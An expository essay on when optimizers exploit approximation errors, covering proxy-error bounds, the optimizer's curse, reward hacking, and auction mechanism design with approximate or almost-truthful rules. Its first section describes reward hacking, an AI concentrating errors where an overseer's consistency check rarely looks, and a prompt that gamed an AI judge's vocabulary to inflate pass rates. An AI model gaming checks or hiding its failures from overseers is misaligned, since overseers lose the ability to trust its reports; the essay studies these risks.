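# Which approximation errors a strong optimizer can exploit and which are provably harmless

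## What it means for an optimizer to exploit an approximation error

Many systems decide by computing a number for each option and choosing the option with the best number. Auction software picks the allocation of goods with the highest computed value. A route planner picks the road with the lowest predicted travel time. An AI company trains a language model towards the answers that a scoring program rates highest. In nearly all these cases, the number only approximates what the designer wants.

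The *true objective* is what the designer wants. It is usually impractical to compute directly, because it is too vague or would take too many resources. The *proxy* is the computable stand-in that the system optimizes or checks. The *approximation error* is the difference between the two, or more generally between any approximate model or algorithm and the exact one. The *optimizer* is whatever makes the choices, such as a search program, a training process, or a bidder in an auction.

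An error is *exploitable* if an optimizer can find it and reproduce it for gain, which for a search program means a higher proxy score. Here, an error is *harmless* if a proved bound limits the damage it causes under every optimizer in a stated class. A harmless error can still do some damage, but the bound does not loosen for stronger optimizers in that class.

The option an optimizer chooses is often a *policy*, the rule by which an agent or AI model chooses its actions or outputs. A policy's true value is the average true reward it earns. *Regret* is how far an optimizer's result falls short of a stated benchmark, which for a single choice is usually the best option available.

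### Small errors everywhere

Write V(x) for the true value of option x and P(x) for its proxy value. Suppose that the two differ by at most ε on every option, so that the *uniform error*, the largest error over all options, is at most ε. Let a be the option with the highest proxy value and b the option with the highest true value. Then:

- V(a) ≥ P(a) − ε, because the proxy overrates a by at most ε.
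- P(a) ≥ P(b), because a has the highest proxy value.
- P(b) ≥ V(b) − ε, because the proxy underrates b by at most ε.

Chaining the three lines gives V(a) ≥ V(b) − 2ε, so the option that maximizes the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Hajek and Raginsky (2019) call this the "mismatched minimization lemma" in *ECE 543*, their lecture notes on statistical learning theory, and state it for minimizing a cost. The factor of 2 is necessary. If b has true value 2ε, a has true value 0, and both have proxy value ε, the optimizer may choose a and lose the full 2ε.

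The proof doesn't depend on the number of options or the method of search, so the same bound holds for a vastly faster optimizer. An optimizer that stops early, at a proxy value δ below the maximum, loses at most 2ε + δ. Any option's true value is at least its proxy value minus ε, however the option was chosen.

Sampling is one way to get a small uniform error. Suppose a designer scores M options, each by its average result on n independent test cases, with every result between 0 and 1. Hajek and Raginsky show that, with probability at most 2M·exp(−2nε²), at least one estimate is off by ε or more. To keep every error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, the designer needs about 2,120 test cases for 1,000 options and only about 3,500 for a million. This bound requires the designer to fix the list of options before drawing the test cases.

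### Small errors on average

An agent can choose among 1,000 options. For 999 of them, the true value and the proxy value are both 0.5. The last has a true value of 0 and a proxy value of 1. The *average error*, the mean over options drawn at random, is only 0.001. Choosing at random gives an expected true value of 0.4995, but an optimizer that maximizes the proxy picks the last option and gets a true value of 0.

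Intermediate amounts of search do intermediate damage. An optimizer that draws 10 different options at random and keeps the highest-scoring one expects 0.495. With 100 draws it expects 0.45, and with all 1,000 it gets 0. The 2ε bound still holds, but the uniform error is 1, so the bound permits a loss of 2 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. An average error describes the options that a particular distribution supplies, and an optimizer shifts the distribution. (Loss bounds for learned rewards therefore lean on coverage, meaning how well the data include whatever the optimized policy does.)

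The example is contrived, but ordinary curve fitting can produce the same failure. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) considers a treatment whose benefit rises linearly with intensity, peaks just short of full intensity and then drops to zero. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin. If the drop occupies the last 1% of the range, the mean squared error is about 0.003 times the square of the best possible benefit. The fitted line is highest at full intensity, where it predicts 99.5% of the best possible benefit but the patient gets none. A second line fitted to fresh data has the same slope, so comparing the two lines does not expose the problem.

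### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option an optimizer chooses tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to be chosen if its value was overestimated.

Suppose 1,000 options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each option's value has an independent error drawn from the standard normal distribution. The largest of the 1,000 errors is about 3.2 on average, so the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth about 3.2 when it is worth zero. The average largest error is 0.85 with 3 options and about 2 with 30.

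The decision-maker has lost nothing here, though, because every other option would also have delivered nothing. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish disappointment from regret in business experiments. Disappointment is the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value. Regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. Correcting the estimate without changing the choice does not change regret, because regret depends only on which option is chosen.

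The two can even move in opposite directions. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recomputed the disappointment for three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, again with standard normal errors:

| Distance between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
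| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment is greatest at distance 0, where the regret is zero. At distance 1 the disappointment is smaller, but the optimizer picks wrongly 27% of the time, with a regret of at least 1 each time it does, so the expected regret is at least 0.27.

Suppose one of the 1,000 noisy options is truly worth 1 and the rest are worth zero. The maximizer finds the good one only about 1.7% of the time, for an expected regret of about 0.98, while a random chooser finds it 0.1% of the time. Independent, unbiased noise removes most of the benefit of searching, but the maximizer still does better than random choice, whereas the single overrated option in the earlier example made it do worse.

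A forecast that overstates a policy's benefits matters to the people paying for the policy because of that forecast, even if the policy is no worse than the alternatives. Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could beat a random one. A standard evaluation method still estimated employment gains of around 60%, comparable to the 22–75% in published studies of real refugee data. After seeing the critique, one of the teams behind those studies produced new estimates that do not rely on a predictive model. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from a data-driven policy, 53 used an evaluation open to this bias, and 35 evaluated the policy with the same model that had produced it.

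### Errors that leave the ranking alone

The 2ε bound is sufficient for safety but not necessary. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The proxy can be wrong by any amount on every option, and the optimizer still picks the best one, because an error affects the choice only if it changes how the options rank.

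Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy has a higher proxy value than another but a lower true value. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable, since no set of rooms has a higher proxy value than another but a lower true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would value twice as much.

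A small change in the true values can make a harmless proxy exploitable. If the kitchen is really worth 2 and the other two rooms 1 and 1.5, a proxy that counts each room as 1 never reverses a pair. But with the kitchen worth 3, the proxy reverses one, because it still scores the attic plus the bedroom above the kitchen alone, even though together they are worth only 2.5.

This standard is very demanding for real systems. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the optimizer may use any randomized policy, a non-constant proxy either reproduces the true ranking exactly or reverses some pair. But their definition ignores the size of a reversal, so it treats one between two nearly equal policies the same as a disastrous one. By the argument behind the 2ε bound, a proxy with a uniform error of ε can reverse only pairs whose true values lie within 2ε of each other.

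### Optimizers that learn from the answers

So far the optimizer has chosen once, but most real optimizers choose repeatedly, adjusting after they see each score. The theory of online learning models this as a game in which a player picks an action each round and an adversary sets the losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, distinguish an *oblivious adversary*, whose losses depend only on the current action, from an *adaptive adversary*, whose losses may also depend on all the player's earlier actions. Regret in this setting usually means the player's total loss minus that of the best fixed action.

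An adaptive opponent need not be malicious. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) points out that ordinary optimization procedures also base each step on earlier estimates, and that an analyst who picks each question after seeing previous answers can fit the quirks of the sample. The sampling guarantee above fails for this reason, since it covers options fixed in advance, while a training process keeps producing new options in response to the scores.

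Adaptivity also undermines guarantees that limit only the number of mistakes. In *Handling adversarial errors*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an example in which an AI states whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. An overseer checks the answer by asking the same question about each half of the range and testing whether the answers are consistent. The overseer then picks a half at random and repeats the process, down to a claim about a single number that a person can verify. If the AI is wrong about just one number, its final answer is wrong, but all its answers agree with each other and the check reaches the faulty claim only about once in 8,000 attempts.

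The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raises the same worry about proofs that an AI system will behave honestly in all but a fraction ε of cases. Standard learning theory treats those failures as randomly distributed. In the worst case for safety, a capable model controls which cases it fails in.

### What to ask about an error

Four facts about an error largely determine what it can cost.

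- **How large it is at its worst.** A proof that the uniform error is small settles the matter, and the other three facts can only improve on the 2ε bound.
- **Where it lies.** If the odd option among the 1,000 had been an underrated one, with true value 0.5 and proxy value 0, the maximizer would have lost nothing.
- **Whether the optimizer can find it and repeat it.** Wahi separates the behaviour that a method could produce in principle from the behaviour that a given search discovers. Once discovered, a flaw can spread. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt copied an AI judge's favourite vocabulary and raised one pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision of the system's defect-finding stayed the same. A saved prompt applies the trick to every later input.
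- **Whether it changes which option ranks higher,** and by how much true value.

Theorems, experiments and field reports each give limited evidence about whether an optimizer can exploit an error. A theorem covers every optimizer in its class, including ones that nobody has built yet, but only under its assumptions, and "the error is at most ε everywhere" is very hard to verify for a learned reward model. Experiments can test such assumptions by planting a known error, or by holding back a more accurate measure of the truth, and checking whether an optimizer finds the error. A negative result applies only to that optimizer with that budget, and a stronger one may succeed. Field reports show that exploitation happens in systems people use, but they include only what somebody noticed and rarely give a count of the cases where nothing went wrong. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement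 Learning* warns that developers who fix each flaw as they catch it are likely to leave the harder-to-catch ones in place, so a falling number of reports is weak evidence that the errors are gone.

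## Auction theorems on approximate allocation rules

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to make good collective decisions using information from people with a stake in the result. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns the reports of these people, called agents, into an outcome and payments. It is *truthful*, or incentive compatible, if no agent ever gains by misreporting. The agents are the optimizers here, since each can search for a report that exploits the mechanism's errors. If the mechanism is truthful, no agent acting alone will find one.

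Most of the theorems concern combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of items, such as radio spectrum licences for neighbouring regions. Each bidder privately knows what every bundle is worth to them. The designer wants to maximize *welfare*, the total value of the items to the bidders who receive them.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism works in three steps:

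1. Every bidder reports a value for every bundle.
2. The mechanism picks the allocation with the highest total reported value.
3. Each bidder pays for the loss their presence causes the others, which is the total the others would have had without this bidder minus the total they have now.

With a single item, this means that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Write v(x) for what allocation x is really worth to one bidder, R(x) for the total value the other bidders report for x, and C for the reported total the others would have in this bidder's absence. The bidder pays C − R(x), so the payoff is

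v(x) − [C − R(x)] = [v(x) + R(x)] − C.

The bidder's report cannot change C, so the bidder wants the allocation that maximizes v(x) + R(x), the total welfare based on the bidder's true values and everyone else's reports. An exact optimizer maximizes this sum when the bidder reports truthfully, so no false report can give the bidder a better result, whatever the others report and however hard the bidder searches.

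This guarantee covers bidders acting alone but not coalitions. Suppose one bidder values two items together at 10, and two others each want one item and value it at 4. If everyone bids truthfully, the first bidder wins both items and pays 8. If the other two agree to bid 10 each, they win the items and pay nothing, and welfare falls from 10 to 8.

The other weakness is step 2. Ten bidders and 30 items allow 10³⁰ ways to hand out all the items, and a full report of one bidder's values contains over a billion numbers. Clever search helps in many cases, but the general problem is NP-hard. A fast method for it, meaning one whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham's *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* shows that the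 problem is NP-hard even when each bidder wants only one particular bundle. Large auctions therefore have to use approximate algorithms.

### A greedy rule with VCG payments

Bidder 1 wants items A and B together and values the pair at 10. Bidder 2 wants only A and bidder 3 wants only B, and each values that item at 9. A greedy algorithm serves the highest bid first, then the next-highest bid that still fits. The designer keeps the VCG payment formula but computes every total in it with the greedy algorithm.

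| Bids of 1, 2 and 3 | Winners | True welfare | Payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 9 (all truthful) | 1 | 10 | −8, 0, 0 |
| 10, 11, 9 | 2 and 3 | 18 | 0, 8, 9 |
| 10, 11, no bid | 2 | 9 | 0, −1, 0 |

With truthful bids, bidder 1 gets both items. If bidder 2 bids 11 instead, the algorithm serves bidder 2 first, so bidder 1 can no longer get both items, and bidder 3 gets B. The other bidders' total value would have been 10 without bidder 2 and is now 9, so bidder 2 pays 1 for an item worth 9 and gains 8.

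Exploiting the algorithm's error raised welfare from 10 to 18, the best possible, so an exploitable error is not necessarily harmful. The gain follows from VCG payments, which make each bidder's payoff equal to total welfare minus a constant. A bidder who knows the others' true values therefore lies only when the lie helps the algorithm find a better allocation.

Welfare can fall below its truthful level when bidders have to guess what others will do. In the last row, for example, bidder 3 expects to lose to bidder 1 and doesn't bid, while bidder 2 overbids, expecting bidder 3 to take B. Nobody takes B, and bidder 2 pays 10 for an item worth 9. Truthful bidders can lose money too. In the first row, bidder 1 pays 18 for a bundle worth 10.

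*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) gives an even simpler example, in which a faulty algorithm sells one item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid truthfully, Bob wins. Alice therefore has a reason to bid below Bob, who then has a reason to bid below Alice, and so on. No bid is best against everything the others might do. If Alice bids $1.6 million and Bob goes too low, bidding $0.9 million, Carol wins, and welfare is $1 million instead of the $1.7 million from truthful bidding.

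### Nearly every approximation has this problem

Nisan and Ronen call an allocation algorithm *reasonable* if, whenever only one bidder wants an item, that bidder gets it. They prove that a truthful mechanism with VCG payments is not reasonable if its allocation algorithm is not exactly optimal. So unless fast algorithms exist for all NP-hard problems, every fast, truthful mechanism that uses VCG payments will sometimes fail to give an item to the only bidder who wants it.

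The proof first shows that a truthful mechanism must optimize exactly over its *range*, the set of allocations it ever produces. Suppose that y is the best allocation in the range for some reports v, but the algorithm produces y for other reports w and not for v.

- Switch the bidders one at a time from w to exaggerated reports that put an enormous value on their own share of y. Truthfulness forces the output to stay at y, since otherwise some bidder would gain by swapping one of these reports for the other.
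- Now switch them one at a time from the exaggerated reports to v. Throughout, y remains the best allocation in the range. If the output ever moved away from y, the bidder who had just switched would gain by going back to the exaggeration.

So the algorithm produces y for v, which is a contradiction. If the algorithm is not optimal, some division of the items lies outside its range. If each bidder wants exactly the items they get in that division, the algorithm leaves at least one bidder without an item that only they want.

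The theorem assumes that bidders care only about their own items, that extra items never lower a bidder's value and that values can be arbitrarily large. The first step also sets aside exact ties. Nisan and Ronen leave open whether the result holds for bounded values or randomized algorithms. They also prove that for many cost-minimization problems, such as choosing privately owned network links to carry a broadcast, a truthful mechanism with VCG payments is either exactly optimal or, for some inputs, arbitrarily far from optimal.

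### Approximations that stay truthful

The designer can draw up a list of allocations before seeing any bids and have the algorithm find the exact best one on the list. Such a rule is *maximal in range*, and the VCG proof applies to it unchanged. The approximation error comes only from allocations missing from the list, and no bid can change which ones are missing.

The simplest list contains only the allocations that give every item to one bidder. With n bidders, this guarantees at least 1/n of the best possible welfare, because no bidder's share of the optimum can be worth more than the winner's value for all the items. In the running example, bidder 1 wins and welfare is 10 out of a possible 18. Bidder 2 could win only by paying 10 for items worth 9. *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) describes richer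 lists, which group the items into k bundles and include every way of assigning the bundles to bidders. A list that combines many different groupings of m items gets within a factor of about m/k of the optimum.

**Affine maximizers** generalize the fixed list by giving each bidder a fixed weight and each allocation a fixed bonus. The algorithm maximizes the weighted total exactly, and the payments use the same weights. Nisan and Ronen's theorem extends to approximate affine maximizers.

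**Monotone rules.** More is possible when a bidder's private information is a single number, such as the value of one known bundle. The lecture note *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (Brown University, 2025) proves that payments exist to make such a rule truthful exactly when the rule is *monotone*, meaning that a higher bid never gets the bidder less. If x(v) is the amount a bidder receives after reporting v, and a report of zero costs nothing, the payment has to be

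p(v) = v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

For a bidder who either wins or loses, this is the lowest bid that would still have won.

The greedy rule from the example is monotone. With these payments, bidder 1 wins and pays 9. Bidder 2 could win only by bidding more than 10 and would then pay 10 for an item worth 9. The algorithm makes the same error as before, but bidders can no longer exploit it. Bidder 2 also no longer has a reason to correct it, so welfare stays at 10 instead of 18.

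A greedy rule from Lehmann and colleagues loses less welfare. It divides each bid by the square root of the number of items in the bundle and serves the highest result first. In the example, bidder 1's score falls to about 7.1, so bidders 2 and 3 win and welfare is 18. The rule always gets within a factor of √m of the optimum, and under a standard assumption no fast algorithm, truthful or not, can do substantially better. Requiring truthfulness therefore barely weakens the worst-case guarantee when each bidder wants only one bundle.

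This no longer holds once one bidder wants two different bundles. In Lehmann and colleagues' proof, the algorithm ranks bids by average price per item. There are two items, A and B. Red bids 10 for A, and Green wants either B alone or both items. Green gets both if it bids more than 20 for the pair, and only B otherwise. In a truthful mechanism, the prices Green faces can't depend on Green's own bids. If Green values the pair at just over 20 and B at just under 10, truthfulness requires the pair to cost at most 10 more than B. If Green values the pair at just under 20 and B at nothing, truthfulness requires the pair to cost at least 20 more than B, so no prices satisfy both conditions.

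### The price of truthfulness

For bidders with richer preferences, the known truthful rules give up a lot of welfare. *VC v. VCG* (Mossel, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2009) studies two bidders who each value a bundle at the sum of its items' values, up to a budget. A fast algorithm that need not be truthful can get as close to the optimal welfare as the designer likes. But no fast maximal-in-range rule can guarantee more than 3/4 of the optimum unless NP-hard problems have polynomial-size circuits, which few computer scientists expect.

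The proof adapts the VC dimension, a measure from learning theory of how rich a collection of sets is. A list of allocations *shatters* a group of items if it contains every way of dividing that group between the bidders. Any list that guarantees more than 3/4 of the optimum must shatter a fairly large group. Optimizing exactly over the list then requires solving any auction of that group exactly, which is NP-hard.

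*Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (Dughmi, Fu and Kleinberg, 2009) lowered the limit on the share of the optimum that a fast maximal-in-range rule can guarantee from 3/4 to 1/2, and to 1/k for k bidders. Selling everything as one bundle already achieves 1/k. With ten such bidders, a fast maximal-in-range rule can guarantee only 10% of the optimum, while an algorithm that ignores incentives can get close to 100%.

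*Inapproximability of Truthful Mechanisms via Generalizations of the VC Dimension* (Daniely, Schapira and Shahaf, 2014) shows that no kind of fast deterministic truthful mechanism can match fast non-truthful algorithms in general. For any small ε, it constructs a class of preferences for which a fast non-truthful algorithm gets within a factor of m^ε of the optimum, where m is the number of items, but no fast deterministic truthful mechanism gets within m^(1−ε). With 10,000 items and ε = 0.1, those factors are about 2.5 and 4,000, ignoring constants.

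These limits come from computing time, and much less is known when communication is the only constraint. According to *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026), the best known deterministic truthful mechanisms for general preferences get within a factor of about m/log m of the optimum, while non-truthful ones get within √m, and nobody has proved that this gap is necessary. Qiu proves that m/log m is the best possible, up to a constant, under a stricter requirement that truth-telling remain best even if the other bidders behave erratically during a multi-round auction. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) proves a gap under the ordinary requirement for a special case with three bidders. In that case, truthful mechanisms can't guarantee more than 0.366 of the optimum, while non-truthful ones can guarantee half.

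Randomization helps a great deal. For bidders with diminishing returns, randomized truthful mechanisms get within a factor of about (log log m)² of the optimum, where m is the number of items. This factor grows very slowly with m. Another option is to use mechanisms that are only almost truthful, meaning that a bidder can gain at most a small amount by lying.

In some problems, requiring truthfulness worsens the best result a designer can guarantee, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a designer assigns tasks to n machines and wants the last task to finish as early as possible. Each machine's owner privately knows how long every task would take on it, and a machine that is fast at one task may be slow at another. No deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee better than n times the optimal finishing time. *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (2026)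 credits the proof to Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács. The proof settled a conjecture by Nisan and Ronen.

### Letting bidders improve the allocation

Nisan and Ronen's *second-chance mechanism* relies on the fact that, under VCG payments, bidders lie only to help the algorithm. Each bidder reports their values and submits an *appeal*, a program that takes everyone's reports and suggests different inputs for the algorithm. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each suggestion. It then compares the resulting allocations using the original reports, keeps the best and charges VCG payments.

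In the greedy example, bidder 2 can truthfully report 9 and submit an appeal asking the mechanism to also try a bid of 11. The algorithm finds an allocation worth 10 with the original bid and one worth 18 with the appeal, and the mechanism keeps the second. If bidder 3 does not bid, the appeal produces an allocation worth 9, and the mechanism discards it. If everyone reports truthfully, welfare is never lower than the algorithm would have achieved alone.

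The mechanism is not strictly truthful, since the theorem about VCG payments applies to it too. Nisan and Ronen argue that a truthful report is instead *feasibly dominant*, meaning that the bidder knows of no situation in which another action would be better. They prove this for bidders who have studied only the allocation algorithm and not one another's appeals, provided the time limit on appeals is long enough to run whatever calculation the bidder would have used to choose a lie. They extend the result to bidders who have studied a limited number of possible appeals, but this requires a longer time limit. A bidder who knows a lot about the others' appeals may still gain by lying. The protection therefore depends on limits to what bidders can work out, and a sufficiently capable bidder could exceed them. Nisan and Ronen had not tested the mechanism and called for experiments.

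*Implementation in Advised Strategies* (Cai, Thomas and Weinberg, 2019) analyzes an auction that visits bidders one at a time, posts a price on each remaining item and lets the bidder buy any set. Finding the best set to buy is NP-hard, so the designer supplies an advice program that takes a bidder's tentative choice and returns either the same choice or a better one. The only assumption is that bidders don't settle for a choice the program could improve. A bidder with unlimited computing power satisfies this automatically, because it can find the best set itself. For bidders with diminishing returns and m items, the auction runs fast and gets within a factor of about (log log m)³ of the optimum, whereas no fast truthful mechanism can do substantially better than √m.

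## Mechanism theorems on almost truthful rules and misjudged preferences

A mechanism is *ε-incentive compatible*, or almost truthful, if no agent can gain more than ε by misreporting, whatever the other agents report. Auctions designed by computer often meet only a Bayesian version of this standard. In that version each agent has a *type*, which is a full description of their preferences, and the designer knows how likely each type is. A mechanism is *ε-Bayesian incentive compatible* (ε-BIC) if, for every type of every agent,

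(average payoff from the best misreport) − (average payoff from the truth) ≤ ε.

The averages are over the other agents' types, assuming the others report truthfully. If ε = 0, the mechanism is BIC, so no type gains on average by lying.

### What a small gain can cost the designer

ε limits the agent's gain but not the designer's loss. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example, stated here for 100 equally likely buyer types. A seller charges $1 for a basic product and $10 for a premium one. Ninety-nine types value the basic product at $1 and the premium one at nothing. The last type values the basic product at $1.01 and the premium one at $10.

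The last buyer gains a cent by posing as an ordinary buyer, which costs the seller $9. The seller would still lose $9 if the gain were a hundredth of a cent. Cutting the premium price to $9.99 removes the reason to lie and costs the seller only a cent on each premium sale.

### Converting an almost truthful mechanism into a truthful one

Conitzer and colleagues' procedure makes such repairs for any ε-BIC mechanism in which the agents' types are independent. For one agent with equally likely types, it works like this:

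1. Call each type's outcome and payment its package. Draw an arrow from type A to type B if A likes B's package at least as much as A's own, and label the arrow with A's gain from switching.
2. Look for a loop of arrows with at least one positive gain, and give each type in the loop the next type's package. Every type ends up at least as well off and total payments stay the same, so welfare cannot fall.
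3. When no such loops remain, find a type that still gains by lying but whose own package no other type strictly prefers. Lower the payment of this type, and of every type whose arrows lead to it, until one of the gains disappears or a new arrow appears.
4. If a new loop has formed, go back to step 2. Otherwise repeat step 3 until nobody gains by lying.

Only step 3 reduces revenue. Removing one type's gain lowers each payment by at most ε, so removing the gains of all m types lowers revenue by at most mε. If some types are more likely than others, step 2 swaps packages only part of the time, so that the mechanism hands out each package as often as before. With several agents, the designer treats each one separately, using packages averaged over the other agents' types. Welfare never falls, and revenue falls by at most ε times the total number of types.

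That total can be large. Suppose there are 100 products and 100 equally likely buyers. Buyer 1 values only product 1, at $1. Every other buyer j values product j at $j, product j − 1 at a cent less, and nothing else. The seller charges $j for product j, so each buyer after the first could gain $0.99 by posing as the previous buyer. A truthful mechanism with maximum welfare must still sell product j to buyer j. Product 1 can't cost more than $1, or buyer 1 will leave. Product 2 can then cost at most $1.01, or buyer 2 will pose as buyer 1. Product 3 can cost at most $1.02, and so on. Average revenue falls from $50.50 to about $1.50.

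Conitzer and colleagues use a similar example to argue that no conversion that preserves welfare can guarantee a much smaller loss. (In their version the buyers value the two products equally, which leaves a loophole, since the seller can drop every even-numbered product without losing any welfare and keep almost all the revenue. The one-cent preference closes it.)

In this example the seller would do far better to tolerate the lies, because each buyer would buy the next product down and average revenue would fall by only $0.99. Dropping the even-numbered products would also work. The resulting mechanism would be truthful, earn $50 on average and lose half a cent of welfare. The theorem compares the converted mechanism with what the original would earn from truthful agents, so it does not show that converting is better than leaving the original alone.

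### Small gains on average

The procedure needs ε to limit the gain of every type. Auctions trained by machine learning often limit only the average gain over types, and Conitzer and colleagues prove that this can be too weak when some types are rare. Three types of buyer are enough to show the problem:

| Share of buyers | Values | Buys, when truthful |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | X at $10, Y at $9.99 | X for $10 |
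| 1% | Y at $10, Z at $9.99 | Y for $10 |
| 1% | Z at $1 | Z for $1 |

Only the buyers of Y gain by lying, by $8.99 each, or an average of 9 cents over all buyers. To stop them without reducing welfare, the seller must cut the price of Y to $1.01. The buyers of X would then switch to Y unless X cost at most $1.02, so average revenue falls from $9.91 to $1.02. If each rare type made up only 0.01% of buyers, the average gain would be less than a tenth of a cent, but the price cuts would still reduce average revenue by about $9. Again, a seller willing to give up a little welfare could withdraw Z instead.

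### Converting without exact averages

The designer may also be unable to compute the packages. With ten agents of 100 types each, an exact average runs over 10¹⁸ combinations of the other agents' types. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2020) gives a polynomial-time conversion for a designer who can only run the original mechanism on chosen reports and observe the results.

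They build on replica-surrogate matching. The designer draws two random lists of types for an agent and adds the agent's reported type to the first list. An algorithm then matches the two lists to maximize total payoff, and the agent enters the original mechanism under the matched type. In effect, the algorithm finds a profitable misreport for the agent. VCG payments for the match remove any reason for the agent to misreport to the algorithm.

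This argument requires exact optimization, so it fails when the payoffs are estimated from samples. Suppose one match always pays 0.001, while another pays 1 with probability 0.002 and otherwise slightly less than zero, for the same average of 0.001. An exact algorithm treats the two alike. But an algorithm that takes 100 samples will draw only negative payoffs from the second match about 82% of the time and reject it. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem with a *Bernoulli factory*, a procedure that uses random samples to make a choice with exactly the right probabilities, without estimating the averages. Agents can then no longer exploit the noise, even though the samples are as noisy as before.

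For n agents with up to m types each, and values between 0 and 1, the guarantees compare as follows:

| | Conitzer and colleagues | Cai and colleagues, if agents can opt out | Cai and colleagues, any outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Never falls | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Revenue loss | At most ε × total number of types | On the order of n√ε | On the order of nmε |
| Information needed | Average outcome and payment for every report | Samples of agents' types | Full type probabilities |

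With 10 agents, 1,000 types each and ε = 0.0001, Conitzer and colleagues' bound is 1, while n√ε is 0.1 before an unspecified constant.

All these conversions produce Bayesian truthfulness, which protects the designer only if the type probabilities are right and the other agents report truthfully. Conitzer and colleagues prove that for some ε-BIC mechanisms, no mechanism that is truthful whatever the other agents report earns nearly the same revenue.

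### Sellers who misjudge their buyers

Madarász and Prat (2017) show in *Sellers with misspecified models* that a designer can also lose a lot by being very slightly wrong about what the possible types want. A profit-maximizing seller raises prices until buyers are just willing to choose the intended product, so a tiny misjudgement of their preferences can lead buyers to choose a much less profitable one.

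Suppose a seller has two products that cost nothing to make. The seller believes that half the buyers value Premium at $50 and Basic at $20, and that the other half value both at $20. The best prices are then $50 and $20, for an average profit of $35 per buyer. But the first group actually values Premium at $49 and Basic at $21, so everyone buys Basic and the average profit is $20.

| Pricing | Premium | Basic | First group buys | Average profit |
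|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | $50 | $20 | Basic | $20 |
| $10 off everything | $40 | $10 | Basic | $10 |
| 20% of profit shared | $40 | $16 | Premium | $28 |

If each valuation were off by a cent instead of a dollar, the original prices would still earn only $20. The 2ε bound for choosing among options doesn't help, because it depends on the error in predicted *profit*. That error is about $15 in both cases, since it depends on which product the buyers choose.

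Madarász and Prat's remedy is to compute the best menu for the model and then give buyers a fixed share of each product's profit as a discount. More profitable products get larger discounts, which gives buyers a reason to stay with those products. An earlier version, *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (2010), derives the size of the share. Let d be the largest error in any valuation, measured as a fraction of the highest possible profit, and let τ be the share.

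- The errors can shift a buyer's preference between two products by at most 2d.
- Sharing adds τ times the difference in profit to the appeal of the more profitable product. A buyer therefore switches to a less profitable one only if the difference is at most 2d/τ.
- The discount itself costs at most τ.

The total, τ + 2d/τ, is smallest when τ = √(2d), where it equals 2√(2d). The best menu for the model may also differ from the best menu for real buyers, and the same argument limits the loss from this difference to 2√(2d). The seller therefore loses at most 4√(2d) compared with the best possible menu.

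In the example, d is 1/50, which gives the 20% share in the table. The bound allows a loss of $40, more than the seller could earn on average, while the actual shortfall is $6. With errors of one cent, the share falls to 2%, the bound to $4 and the actual shortfall to about $0.70. The guarantee is useful only when the errors are very small, but unlike the original prices, it improves as the errors shrink.

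Madarász and Prat also prove that no adjustment of the model's prices can guarantee a vanishing loss unless it gives larger discounts to more profitable products. Their proof uses a specially built market, though they argue that the same kind of jump is common when buyers differ in several ways. The remedy requires a correct upper limit on the error for every buyer. It also assumes that the cost of serving a buyer depends only on the product, which rules out insurance.

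### Actions the designer did not foresee

Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) studies an employer who knows only some of the actions a worker could take. Each action has a cost to the worker and produces a random output. The employer sees only the output, cannot pay less than zero, and judges a contract by its worst case over all the actions the worker might have that the employer doesn't know about.

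A *linear contract*, which pays the worker a fixed share of output, guarantees the employer a minimum profit. Suppose the worker gets one third of output and knows an action that would earn them 400 after costs. Any action they prefer must earn them at least 400, and the employer keeps twice what the worker is paid, so the employer gets at least 800. This guarantee holds however clever the worker is at finding new actions.

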